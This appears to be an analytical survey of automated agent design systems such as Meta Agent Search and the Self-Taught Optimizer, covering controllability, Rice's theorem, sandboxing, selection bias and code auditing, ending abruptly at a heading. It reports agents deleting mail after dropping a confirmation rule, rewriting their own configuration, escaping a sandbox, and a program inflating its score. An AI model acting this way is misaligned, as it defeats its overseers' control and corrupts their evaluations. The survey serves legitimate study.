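# Controllability and safety when AI systems write agents as unrestricted code

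## Agents written as code, and what it means to control them

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by calling a foundation model (a large pretrained model, most often a language model), usually several times and often with tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Engineers wrote the early agents by hand. Since about 2023, researchers have also built AI systems that write the code of a new agent, test it, store the result, and draw on what they have stored when they write the next one. If such a system works in a general programming language, it can in principle produce any agent that a computer can run. That freedom also makes it harder for people to know what a new agent will do, to confine it, and to reverse what it has done. How much harder, and in which of these respects, is less clear than the literature sometimes suggests.

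### The design loop

In the textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, an agent is a model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that builds prompts, calls tools and processes answers. A complete harness can be very short. This one answers arithmetic questions:

```python
def forward(task):
    tries = [model("Reply with a number only: " + task) for _ in range(3)]
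    if tries[0] == tries[1] == tries[2]:
        return tries[0]
    return model("Pick the best answer to " + task + ": " + str(tries))
```

The program asks the model the same question three times. It returns the common answer if all three agree, and otherwise makes a fourth call to choose among them. The model never changes, so another agent built on it would differ only in its code and prompts.

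Suppose this program answers 61 out of 100 questions correctly. A meta agent, an agent whose task is to write or revise other agents, reads the program and its score and proposes a variant that also checks the arithmetic in Python. The system runs the variant on the same 100 questions, and the evaluator, which is the set of tests together with the scoring code, gives it a score of 68. The system adds the variant and its score to an archive, which the meta agent reads before it writes again. After fifty rounds, the archive holds a family tree of programs. An agent's lineage is the chain of revisions from the first program to that agent.

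Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, described this as an optimisation problem with three parts. The search space S is the set of agents that the system is able to express. The search algorithm decides which of them to try next. The evaluator supplies a score f(a) for each agent a. The aim is then to find the agent in S with the highest score:

a* = arg max f(a), over all a in S

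*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Madžar and Mekterović, 2026), a survey of thirty-three methods that shares its title with Hu and colleagues' paper, defines f more fully as the agent's average usefulness across tasks minus a penalty for the cost of running it. Only a minority of the systems it reviews treat cost as a real objective. Safety could enter f in the same way, and Hu and colleagues list it among the things an evaluator might measure, but the common choice for f is accuracy on a set of validation questions, and the search does not select for any property that f omits.

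The score is also only an estimate from a limited number of questions, so the top agent in a large archive may rank first partly by luck. Careful experimenters therefore keep a held-out test of questions they did not use to guide the search or choose the winner. To compute f(a), the system also has to run a, which is code that perhaps nobody has read, so it needs a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and resources the running code can reach.

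### What the generator may change

Design systems differ a good deal in how much of an agent they can rewrite. Ordered from the narrowest search space to the widest:

| Search space | What the generator may change | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | The wording of instructions | Control flow, tools, all code | PromptBreeder |
| Graphs of fixed operators | Which ready-made steps run, and in what order | The code of each step | AFlow, MermaidFlow |
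| A function inside a fixed framework | Everything in that function | The surrounding framework and the evaluator | Meta Agent Search |
| The agent's whole codebase | Its tools, prompts and control code | The outer loop and the evaluator | Darwin Gödel Machine |
| The improvement procedure too | Also the code that proposes improvements | Tasks, parent selection and evaluation, in the published experiments | Hyperagents |

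In the arithmetic agent, a prompt-only system could only reword the two prompts. A graph system could replace "ask three times" with "ask, then review". A system that writes the whole function could make either change, and could also add a line that deletes a directory. One search space is more expressive than another if it contains everything in the other and more. Each search space in the table contains the ones above it, provided the wider systems can also set prompts.

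Hu and colleagues favour code because languages such as Python are Turing-complete, which means they can express any computation a computer can carry out. A search over Python programs could therefore in theory reach every possible agent. Madžar and Mekterović point out that in practice the search space is the foundation model's prior over code, which is the far smaller set of programs the model is likely to write.

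Because Python is Turing-complete, a single function can already compute whatever a whole codebase can. The last three rows of the table therefore differ in what the generator may overwrite, not in what an agent could compute. The code it may overwrite can include the logging and checks that people rely on.

The designs in the narrower rows are also less restricted than they look. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) considered an agent that may use only tools from an approved list. If the list includes an interpreter, the agent can pass it a forbidden program as data while still requesting only approved tools. Similarly, a graph of vetted operators can contain an unrestricted program if one of the operators runs Python. Franco and Gershenson also showed that agents that are provably safe alone can be unsafe in combination, so vetting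 each operator is not enough to establish that the graph is safe.

Madžar and Mekterović call free code search "maximally expressive but minimally controllable". They base this judgement on reading the designs and did not measure controllability. The word "controllable" also covers several abilities, and a system can have some of them without the others.

### Five kinds of control

People control generated agents to the extent that they can predict what an agent will do before it runs, limit its effects while it runs, steer the search that produces it, inspect what the search has made, and undo the results.

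Predicting what an agent will do is harder than reading its code. Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, distinguish the workflow template, which is the reusable design, from the graph that a particular run follows and from the execution trace, which records the run's states, actions, observations and costs. Predicting an agent means knowing something about its traces before it runs. The arithmetic agent's template is the five lines above, but they don't determine whether the fourth call happens, because that depends on what the model answers.

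Limiting an agent requires much less understanding of its code. A process with no network connection can't send email, whatever its code looks like. Steering works through the choice of tests, the instructions to the meta agent and the rule for picking parents from the archive, so it affects the whole population of programs but only loosely controls any one of them.

Hu and colleagues count it as a safety advantage that people can read program code but not network weights. Madžar and Mekterović are less enthusiastic because the code, though nominally readable, gradually accumulates opaque control flow. Ease of inspection also depends on the form of the code. A machine can check a graph of typed operators for validity more easily than free-form code, though a human reviewer may learn more from a readable Python function.

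Some existing methods help undo what an agent has done. Van Duijn and colleagues describe Shepherd, a system in which a supervising program can roll back, fork, modify and resume another agent's execution trace. An archive of agents also helps because it keeps earlier versions. But a rollback restores only the state that the system recorded, so it cannot recall a message that was already sent. Deleting a bad agent from an archive also does not remove what its descendants copied from it.

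People can confine a program to a tight sandbox without being able to read its code, and they can read every line of a program that holds the administrator's password. Any claim that expressive search spaces are "less controllable" therefore needs to specify whether people lose the ability to understand the agent or the ability to restrict it.

### Rice's theorem and what it leaves possible

Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, sets a limit on predicting what programs will do. It concerns semantic properties, which are properties of a program's behaviour, such as whether it will ever delete a file, rather than of its text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", which a simple search can check. The theorem shows that if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no general procedure can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly, in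 finite time, whether it has that property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives the everyday examples of whether an agent uses only approved interfaces and whether it stays within its refund limit.

An example from Pérez-Acle (2026), *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows why. A gatekeeper reads each program that an AI assistant submits and must decide whether it will ever open a safe. For any computation, one can write a program that first runs the computation and then opens the safe. It therefore opens the safe only if the computation finishes. A gatekeeper who judged all such programs correctly could tell whether each computation finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every computation.

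Such a program can be short and simple. One of Pérez-Acle's programs searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. Proving that it never opens the safe would prove Goldbach's conjecture. In the simulations, the program passed every test run of up to a million steps, because the conjecture is known to hold for all the numbers it could check in that time.

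(Strictly, Rice's theorem concerns the function that a program computes, while opening a safe or escaping from a sandbox is a property of the run, as *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out. The argument from halting covers those cases directly.)

If the safe opens, the observer has proof of a violation, but however long it stays shut, the observer can't prove that it will never open. Other rules are harder to check. Pérez-Acle proved that for "never let the output depend on a secret" and "always answer eventually", no method can confirm every violation or every case of compliance. Franco and Gershenson apply the same kind of reasoning to agents, showing that for any predictor that always returns a verdict, one can build an agent that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts.

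A gatekeeper would rarely meet such a program if programs came at random. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million small random programs, of which 1.6% broke the safety rule. Test runs of eight steps wrongly passed up to 30% of the violators among the longest programs, while runs of 128 steps or more missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. But generated agents are not random, because a design loop keeps the programs that do well on its tests and so selects on what the evaluator can observe. Its products probably fall somewhere between the random and adversarial cases, and the simulation does not show where.

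The theorem rules out one procedure for all programs. It leaves a good deal standing.

People can still verify particular programs. A reader can prove in a minute that the arithmetic agent makes at most four model calls, because the loop runs three times and at most one call follows it. A scheme called proof-carrying code requires every program to come with a proof of its safety that a machine can check.

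They can also restrict the language, or accept only programs of a recognisable form. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small extension programs to an operating system's kernel, admits only extensions it can prove safe. This is a static check, one made on a program's text or structure before it runs, and it rejects some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle measured this loss on complete sets of tiny machines, using the crudest possible check, which admits a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. The check admitted no unsafe machines, but the share of safe machines it admitted fell with size, from 71.9% of those with three states to 47.3% of those with five.

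Finally, people can limit what any program is able to reach without predicting what it will do. Sandboxes, time limits and monitors that block forbidden operations as a program attempts them all work this way. A time limit also makes the prediction problem solvable, but Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always right must, on some programs, do about as much computation as running the program for the whole allotted time. In the worst case, then, checking the code in advance takes no less computation than running it in a sandbox. Franco and Gershenson classify the bounded problem as PSPACE-complete, which means nobody knows a fast general method for solving it.

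But a sandbox is a program, and passing its tests does not prove that it will contain an agent. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, OpenAI had tested and validated a sandbox, but in July 2026 its agents chained together vulnerabilities in it that no test had covered.

So unrestricted code takes away general prediction. It does not, by any theorem, take away confinement.

### Creativity against control

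The earlier paper *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion without computability theory. It discusses open-ended search, a process modelled on biological evolution that keeps producing new things instead of converging on a set target. In ordinary machine learning, the designer specifies roughly what is wanted and the algorithm optimises it. In open-ended search, the designer has an ideal objective, such as useful and harmless agents, but can set only explicit incentives, which are a guess at what will encourage invention. In evolution, these incentives are survival and reproduction. The agents that emerge may then have incentives of their own, as humans have hunger and sexual desire, that match neither the explicit incentives nor the ideal objective.

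The designer's influence is therefore indirect, more like an economic regulator's than an engineer's. Tightening the rules can also limit discovery. Ecoffet and colleagues compare a society in which scientists study and share whatever they like, and so may publish a recipe for a weapon, with one that may discover very little because a central agency assigns the topics and restricts what people may share.

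Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI*, restate the tension formally and more strongly. They take their definition from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024): a system is open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. Write L(Mₜ, Aₛ) for the error that an observer who stopped learning at time t makes in predicting the product of a later time s. The two conditions, on average, are:

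- Novelty: for any t < s there is a still later u with L(Mₜ, Aₛ) < L(Mₜ, Aᵤ).
- Learnability: for any t < s < u, L(Mₜ, Aᵤ) > L(Mₛ, Aᵤ).

They conclude from the novelty condition that open-ended systems are intrinsically unpredictable, which limits how well anyone can anticipate harm. They add that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two must reduce the third.

Does novelty require unpredictability? On this definition it does, because the definition says so. But the observer who falls behind is one who stopped watching at time t. By the learnability condition, an observer who keeps watching does better. It follows that a one-time safety review goes stale, which is a useful result and probably the best thing in the formalism. It does not follow that a continuing review must fail. (Nor that it must succeed: the condition makes the updated observer better than the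 outdated one, and puts no ceiling on the updated observer's own error.)

The error L also measures how surprising the whole product is, whereas safety usually depends on a few of its features. For example, if the sandbox has no network, people can know that the next program in an archive will not send email even if they cannot guess what the program will be.

It is also unclear whether the definition fits the design loop. Sheth and colleagues contrast open-ended systems with those that optimise a fixed reward, which gives some basis for prediction. The design loop has a fixed f, but it often also pushes for novelty, since Hu and colleagues ask their meta agent for "interestingly new" agents. It therefore sits somewhere along what Sheth and colleagues call a continuum. To find out how predictable such a process is, Ecoffet and colleagues proposed running a search for a while, forking it into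 copies with different random seeds, and measuring how far the copies diverge.

The step from unpredictability to danger is weaker. Sheth and colleagues define risk as expected harm and describe a failure of certification, in which one product looks acceptable and a later one exceeds the threshold. Novelty and learnability don't by themselves produce that failure. For example, a system that kept producing stranger packing algorithms would satisfy both conditions but might harm nobody. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge the same gap for alignment, where the failure depends on a separate notion of human values.

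Their main example supports the same conclusion. An agent called OpenClaw had been told to ask its user for confirmation before acting on an email inbox. When its working memory filled up, the software compressed the contents and dropped that instruction. The agent began deleting the mail, and the user could not stop it remotely. Deleting email is not a novel behaviour. The harm came from a failure of limiting, because the agent had live access to an inbox and no working off switch. In another of their cases, OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the drift only two weeks later. This case comes closer to supporting their argument, because the agent was changing its own instructions, but the delay was a failure of inspection.

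Sheth and colleagues assert the trilemma without deriving it. Their example is OpenClaw, which reportedly reached 300,000 users within 60 days of launch, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of add-on skills. This shows that a fast-growing ecosystem had poor security, but not that the poor security was unavoidable. Some of their suggested remedies, such as keeping exploration close to behaviours already known to be safe, do trade novelty for safety. Others, such as sandboxing, mostly require time and engineering.

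Ecoffet and colleagues were more tentative, and said that the existing evidence did not settle whether the tension can be resolved. Their biological examples support both sides. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and made foxes tame in only 30 generations. But an attempt to raise honey production produced "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without reducing the problem they were meant to solve. These are a handful of anecdotes, but they share a pattern that the paper does not mention. The fox breeders could not have predicted any particular litter, but they worked with captive animals, so they could inspect each generation and choose which foxes would breed. The toads could not be recalled after their release.

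For a design loop, deployment is the equivalent of release. Ecoffet and colleagues posed the problem of selective discovery, which is how to find the good points in a search space without ever evaluating a catastrophic one. If the sandbox contains the damage, the loop can safely evaluate bad agents and give them low scores. But the sandbox does not help the evaluator detect faults. An agent whose fault does not show up on the evaluator's questions keeps its high score, becomes a parent of later agents, and may be the one that people deploy.

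## Meta Agent Search: a model writes whole agents from scratch

Hu and colleagues used an algorithm called Meta Agent Search to test their case for writing agents as code. GPT-4 was the meta agent and wrote the programs, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 answered the questions inside them. Both models are long out of date, so the scores are now only of historical interest. The loop is still in use, and other groups have rerun it, so the evidence is not limited to the original results.

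### One round of the search

The archive starts with hand-made agents. One has the model reason step by step before it answers, another combines several such answers, and a third has copies of the model debate each other. Each round then runs as follows.

1. The meta agent receives a prompt that contains some framework code, a description of the task, examples of common coding mistakes, and the whole archive with its scores. It replies with its reasoning about what to try next, a name for the new agent, and the code.
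2. It gets its own draft back and judges whether the design is interesting compared with those in the archive. If not, it proposes a different one. It also looks for bugs.
3. It revises the code a second time, using the list of common mistakes.
4. The system runs the new agent on the validation questions. If the program crashes, the meta agent sees the error message and tries to fix the code without changing the idea, up to five times. (According to *MetaAgent-X* (2026), the released code allows three attempts by default.)
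5. The system adds the agent and its score to the archive.

Hu and colleagues ran the search for 25 rounds on a set of visual puzzles and 30 rounds on each of four question-answering tests. They prompted the meta agent for high scores and novelty ("THINK OUTSIDE THE BOX") and didn't mention safety. The repair step catches only crashes, so a program that does something pointless but runs to the end still gets a score and enters the archive. The meta agent receives each agent's code and score, but no log of what the agent did. Hu and colleagues list this as a weakness and suggest that later systems analyse the logs.

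### One function in a fixed framework

The meta agent writes only one part of each agent from scratch, a Python function called `forward` that takes in a question and returns an answer. Hu and colleagues wrote the rest, a framework of fewer than 100 lines that sends prompts to the model, puts the replies into a standard format, and labels each piece of text with its source so that the function can pass it on to the next model call. For the puzzles, they added two tools, one that tries out a proposed solution on the worked examples and one that applies it to the test case. In principle the meta agent could write all of this too, but they thought that would be inefficient.

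The framework saves the meta agent work but does not restrict the code it writes. `forward` is ordinary Python, so it can import any installed library, open files and use the network with whatever permissions the surrounding process has. People wrote the framework, the evaluator and the meta agent's own prompts, and the search does not change them.

Some newer systems let the model change more of the program. In *HarnessFlow* (2026), every candidate is a complete codebase, and a coding agent revises it using a library of ready-made components for memory, control flow and tool use. The coding agent may copy or adapt these components or write its own.

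### The original results

| Test | Best hand-made agent | Best generated agent | Best generated agent, no seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (F1 score) | 65.8 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| Maths (% correct) | 39.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| General knowledge (% correct) | 65.9 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| Graduate-level science (% correct) | 31.6 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The maths questions are grade-school word problems in several languages, and the F1 score measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one. Hu and colleagues treat the third column as their main result. The last column comes from a side experiment in which the archive started empty. In maths, this search did much better than the seeded one, and Hu and colleagues suspect the seeds narrowed the range of ideas the meta agent tried.

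*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* attributes the small gains in general knowledge and science to gaps in GPT-3.5's knowledge, since no arrangement of model calls can supply a missing fact. The emptysqua.re blog's review of the paper makes the same point and adds that the agents could not search the web.

The best generated agent solved 13.7% of the visual puzzles, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-made one. The puzzles come from a collection called ARC and require the solver to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. Hu and colleagues used only those with grids of at most five by five squares.

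### How much of a gain is luck

Luck alone can lift the top agent's score a long way. Take 25 agents, each of which answers any question correctly with a probability of 10%. Give each of them 20 questions, once, and suppose that their errors are independent. On average an agent gets two right. The chance that a particular agent gets five or more right is 4.3%, but the chance that at least one of the 25 does so is

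1 − (1 − 0.043)²⁵ ≈ 67%

For the expected score of the winner, let F(k) be the probability that one agent gets at most k questions right. All 25 stay at or below k with probability F(k)²⁵, so

E[best] = Σ (1 − F(k)²⁵), summed over k = 0 to 19, ≈ 4.96 questions out of 20

That is about 25%, so the experimenter appears to have found an agent two and a half times as good as the rest, although no such agent exists.

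Repeated runs only partly solve this, because they average out the randomness in the model's replies but not the luck in the choice of questions. If each agent takes the 20 questions five times and all 100 answers are independent, the winner's expected score falls to about 16%. But answers to the same question usually aren't independent. An agent that always solves the same five questions and no others scores 25% on every run.

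A held-out test removes both kinds. If the experimenter picks the winner before running the test, the winner's expected score on the fresh questions is 10%, whatever it scored earlier. If all 25 agents take the held-out test and the experimenter reports the highest score, the test becomes another round of selection.

Hu and colleagues partly did this for the puzzles. They ran every generated agent on the 60 test puzzles, five times each, and then chose the three "with the best test accuracy" to try on other models. For the four question-answering tests, they don't say how they picked the agents in their main table. They introduce the three maths agents that they moved to other tests with the word "similarly", which suggests they chose them the same way but doesn't confirm it.

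Choosing the best of many agents by test score could account for roughly half of the gap between 8.0% and 13.7% on the puzzles. If 25 generated agents were all exactly as good as the best hand-made one, at 8.0%, and each gave 300 independent answers, the best of them would be expected to score about 11%. On the three question-answering tests scored by percentage correct, choosing the best of 30 equally good agents in this way would add between three and four points, which is about the size of the gains in general knowledge (3.7 points) and science (3.0). The gain of 14.4 points in maths is far too large to explain this way. It is also supported by separate results on GSM8K, another set of grade-school problems, which played no part in choosing the winning maths agent. That agent scored 69.5% on GSM8K, while the best hand-made agent scored 43.6%.

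These estimates assume independent errors. Agents that share a model and a set of questions tend to fail together, which makes the effect smaller.

The generated puzzle agents did not always beat hand-made ones when moved to other models, though Hu and colleagues' summary says they were consistently ahead. The agent that ranked first of three with GPT-3.5 ranked last on each of the other models, and on Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet it scored slightly below a hand-made agent that criticises and revises its own answer. The agent that had ranked third ranked first each time. Hu and colleagues interpret this reversal as a sign that a weak model needs elaborate feedback and a strong one doesn't. But only one percentage point separated first from third in the original ranking, and each score had a margin of error of nearly four points, so the original order may have been due to chance.

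Later work chooses the winning agent more strictly. For tests without a published agent, *MetaAgent-X* describes running Meta Agent Search, taking the agent with the best validation score, and only then testing it on held-out data. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) also selects a design by its validation performance, then compares it with the starting design over repeated runs on the same test set.

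### Whether the meta agent learns from the archive

The archive is supposed to let the meta agent build on earlier discoveries. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the best puzzle agent, tracing its feedback mechanism to ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored well at first. This history is plausible, but it comes from reading the designs afterwards, and a search without access to earlier designs might have found something just as good.

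El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) ran that comparison in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*. They kept the same models (GPT-4o as designer, GPT-3.5 in the agents), the same four question-answering tests and 30 rounds per search, and changed only which part of the archive the meta agent received. In the cumulative version, it received the whole archive, as in the original. In the parallel version, it received only the seven seed agents, so no new design built on another. In the evolutionary version, it received the seven agents with the best scores so far. They ran each version three times on each test, chose the winner by its score on the questions that guided the search, and tested it on 200 new questions (160 for science).

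| Held-out score | Best seed agent | Whole archive | Seeds only | Seven best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Maths | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| General knowledge | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Science | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The meta agent did worse when it was shown its whole archive than when everything it had made was hidden. This held on all four tests, though most of the average difference comes from maths. On the other three, the gap is between 0.7 and 1.6 points, which is weak evidence with three runs.

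The column for the whole archive is also the closest to a replication of Hu and colleagues' work. The generated agent beat the best seed by 2.8 points in maths, compared with 14.4 in the original, and by 7.1 in reading, compared with 13.6. In science it did slightly worse than the seed. The stricter choice of winner and variation between searches may each explain some of the difference, since the original results apparently come from one search per test.

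El and colleagues present the evolutionary version as the improvement. On average it beats the version that uses the whole archive, but its small lead over the version that ignores earlier designs (60.3 against 60.0 in the search scores) became a small deficit on held-out questions. In the general-knowledge results, the average score of the best agent from the evolutionary search fell from 76.6% on the questions used to select it to 65.8% on new ones. Some of that drop probably comes from harder test questions, because the winners from the other two versions also lost more than eight points.

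The whole-archive searches were also unreliable at producing good agents. In maths, the best fifteen of the thirty agents from such a search averaged 22.4% on the search questions, compared with 39.8% for the best fifteen from a seeds-only search. Some agents in the study got every question wrong.

This is fairly good news for control. If the meta agent gains little from reading earlier designs, an operator could show it only the seeds, which people wrote and can check, and lose little performance. No descendant could then inherit a fault from an earlier generated agent. The result may not hold for newer systems, though, which use the archive differently. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), the designer is a coding agent that chooses which files to open from a file system holding the code, scores and run logs of every earlier attempt. The coding agent in *HarnessFlow* also retrieves only what it needs.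 El and colleagues tested a meta agent that had to take in everything at once, and the long prompt may have caused its failure.

### Similar agents at a higher price

El and colleagues also measured whether the generated agents behaved differently from one another. They recorded which questions each agent got right and compared each pair of records using cosine similarity. For right-or-wrong scores, this is the number of questions both agents solved, divided by the geometric mean of the numbers each solved. The agents were quite similar, and most similar in the evolutionary version.

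This measure tends to score accurate agents as more similar to each other, as El and colleagues acknowledge. Two agents that each solve 90 questions out of 100 must share at least 80 of them, so their similarity is at least 0.89. El and colleagues repeated the analysis with a measure that also counts shared failures, and found similar trends.

Another of their figures is only weak evidence that the agents complement each other. For between 94% and 96% of the questions, depending on the version, at least one of the 90 agents produced by three searches answered correctly. But the science and general-knowledge questions are multiple choice, and if 90 agents guessed at random from four options, at least one would almost certainly be right.

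The agents' similar behaviour fits Madžar and Mekterović's point about the model's prior over code, and it makes the next agent easier to predict. It also makes a second agent from the same archive a poor check on the first, because both tend to make the same mistakes.

Then there is the price. A search cost Hu and colleagues between $300 and $500, mostly for running the agents on questions. When the prompt contains the whole archive, the cost of designing each further agent also grows steadily. El and colleagues asked how many questions an agent must answer before this investment pays off. If the search costs C₀ and the generated agent costs c per question and answers a share p correctly, then over n questions each correct answer costs (C₀ + nc) / np. A seed agent with cost c′ and accuracy p′ pays c′/p′. Setting the two equal gives the break-even point:

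n = C₀ / (pc′/p′ − c)

If a generated agent costs more per correct answer than the seeds, even without the cost of the search, no number of questions can recover that cost. This happened often, because generated agents were on average more expensive to run than the seeds. With seeds-only prompts, the searches broke even at about 15,000 questions for both reading comprehension and general knowledge. They never broke even in any other combination of test and method.

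The calculation treats correct answers as interchangeable. That makes sense if someone can easily recognise right answers and discard wrong ones, which is the setting El and colleagues had in mind. But a hospital that needs the right answer for a particular patient might be willing to pay more for higher accuracy.

Stronger models have not solved the method's problems. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested Meta Agent Search and five other automatic design systems with GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an open model from OpenAI. A baseline that asks the model the same question five times and takes the majority answer usually matched or beat the generated designs, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was a set of very hard maths questions, where the generated designs clearly beat the baseline with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5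 Pro. Jwalapuram and colleagues also examined the designs and found "experts" with overlapping roles, and many systems that in practice amounted to the same majority vote.

They also built a financial reasoning task that splits naturally into parts, and wrote an agent system for it by hand. Their system outperformed the systems found by automatic search, except with GPT-4o. A good division of labour therefore helped on this task, but the automatic searches had failed to find one.

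### What a reader can learn from the code

Hu and colleagues expect readable code to improve safety. They say automated design can produce "explicit, interpretable workflows", which would make agents easier to control and audit. El and colleagues warn that such systems are "difficult to audit or control prior to deployment". Neither group measured auditing, for example by planting a fault in a generated agent and timing how long reviewers take to find it. Hu and colleagues did print the full code of the best puzzle agent, which at least allows a small test of auditing.

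It works like a committee. GPT-3.5 writes five candidate programs for a puzzle, and the agent keeps those that solve at least one worked example. A "human-like" critic and three experts, on efficiency, readability and simplicity, comment on each. The agent merges the comments, has GPT-3.5 revise each program three times, and makes a last call for the final answer. This is the line that merges the comments:

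```python
structured_feedback = ' '.join(set(combined_feedback.split()))
```

The line splits the text into single words, removes duplicates, and joins the rest in arbitrary order. According to the comment beside it, this is meant to avoid redundancy, but it destroys the structure of the "structured feedback" the agent is named after. For example, "The loop is wrong. The colour is right." might become "right. The colour loop wrong. is", and a reader could no longer tell what was wrong.

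A careful reading of the code also shows that the critic and the experts comment only once, on the first version of a program, and that the agent reuses their comments in all three revisions. If none of the five candidates solves an example, the agent never calls the committee, and a single call produces the answer. Depending on the puzzle, the agent makes 6 to 41 model calls. The printed listing would also crash at the final step, because one line calls the revision module where it should create a new one. The error may come from the variable renaming that Hu and colleagues mention, in which case anyone who audits the published version is auditing different code from the code that ran.

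All this supports Hu and colleagues in one respect. The faults are there on the page, where a reader can find them. The reviewer at emptysqua.re, too, accepts that these short programs are easier to interpret than a graph of weighted connections. But names and comments are a poor guide to what the code does, and the search had no reason to correct them, since the agent had the top score. (Hu and colleagues renamed another of their three best agents by hand because its generated name was confusing.)

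Reading the program can also show what it does without showing which parts contribute to its score. ARC checks only whether the output grid is correct, so it is unclear why a readability expert would help. The reviewer suspects that it doesn't, and asks for an experiment that removes the experts one at a time to find out which ones matter.

The disagreement is largely about timing. Hu and colleagues are thinking of someone studying a finished agent, while El and colleagues are concerned with a loop that generates and executes programs unchecked. Meta Agent Search runs each program as soon as the meta agent has revised it, and again after each repair, so a search of 30 rounds can execute up to 180 versions. Having a person read all 180 before they run, at perhaps ten minutes each, would add around 30 hours of work to an automatic process. The decision to deploy comes after the search but before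 the study of the finished agent. There may be only one program left to read by then, so reading it carefully is practical.

Better records would help at that point. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes an outer system that saves a snapshot of every version of an agent, limits how much evaluation the designer can use, and logs each run in a structured form. An auditor can then compare what an agent did with what its code appears to do. Ursekar and colleagues built these features mainly to study and improve optimisation, but the features are just as useful for inspection.

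### Containers, inspections and warnings

Hu and colleagues thought GPT-4 was very unlikely to write openly malicious code in their experiments, but were more concerned that it might do damage through incompetence or poor alignment. They report running all generated code in sandboxed containers, inspecting it by hand for harmful behaviour, and putting warnings in the published code.

The container matters most of the three, but it cannot isolate the agent completely because every agent must call a model on OpenAI's servers. Hu and colleagues don't describe which other connections or files their containers allowed.

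Manual inspection of an agent's code, even every line of `forward`, misses the programs that the agent writes while it runs. In the puzzle experiments, agents use GPT-3.5 to write programs, which the framework then executes. The best agent can produce up to 21 programs per puzzle, and it faced 80 puzzles five times each, so it could have produced as many as 8,400.

In the repository's instructions, Hu and colleagues warn users that they are about to execute untrusted code that may act destructively, and that they accept the risk by using it. The accompanying setup steps, in a public copy of the repository, do not mention a container. The steps are to create a conda environment, which keeps Python packages separate but does not restrict access to files or the network, and then to store an OpenAI key where the program can read it. Anyone who follows only these steps runs the generated agents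 with their own permissions, in a process that holds their key.

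## The Self-Taught Optimizer: does generated code stay inside its sandbox?

A sandbox offers little protection if the code inside can turn it off. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) measured how often a model would write code that disabled the sandbox. Their system is older than Meta Agent Search and keeps a single program, which rewrites itself, instead of an archive.

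### An improver applied to itself

An improver takes code s, a utility function u that scores it, and a language model L, and tries to return a better version of s. Zelikman and colleagues wrote a short first improver by hand, called the seed improver. It sends the model the current code and a description of the utility function, requests several improved versions, scores them all and returns the best.

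An improver is itself code, so it can be its own input, provided there is some way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues used a "meta-utility", which is the average score of the programs that an improver produces on a set D of training tasks:

û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

If an improver produces programs that score 0.6 on one task and 0.8 on another, its meta-utility is 0.7. In each round, the current improver receives its own code, with û as the score to raise, and its output becomes the next improver:

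Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The model may rewrite anything in the improver, including the prompts and the search strategy, but its own weights, the tasks and the scoring functions stay fixed. Because there is no archive to fall back on, a bad rewrite becomes the starting point for the next round.

In the main experiment, the program had to find a hidden pattern in labeled strings of ten bits and use it to label new strings. Each label depends on whether the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd or even, but a few of the labels are wrong. The average score on fresh instances rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, an open model. Only 12% of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 improved the score by 3% or more. Some of GPT-3.5's ideas, such as replacing bits of text at random, did little harm to the short programs written for the task but broke the longer improver.

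Zelikman and colleagues also tested one of the better GPT-4 improvers on five other tasks. It beat the seed improver on all five, most clearly on a logic problem called 3-SAT, where the share of formulas solved rose from 21% to 75%. The gain therefore extended beyond the task that the loop had trained on, though this was a single improver, picked because it had done well.

One program received a falsely high score from an early version of the scoring code, which counted the matches between predicted and true labels and divided by the number of labels. The program returned its predictions in an array of a different shape, and its measured accuracy came out at over 1000%. This probably happened because Python's numerical library compares every prediction with every label when given a column of 20 predictions and a row of 20 labels. About half of the 400 pairs match by chance, and 200 divided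 by 20 is 1000%. This case of reward hacking was easy to notice because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but a fault that raised the score to 90% might have gone unnoticed.

### Limits that disappeared from the prompt

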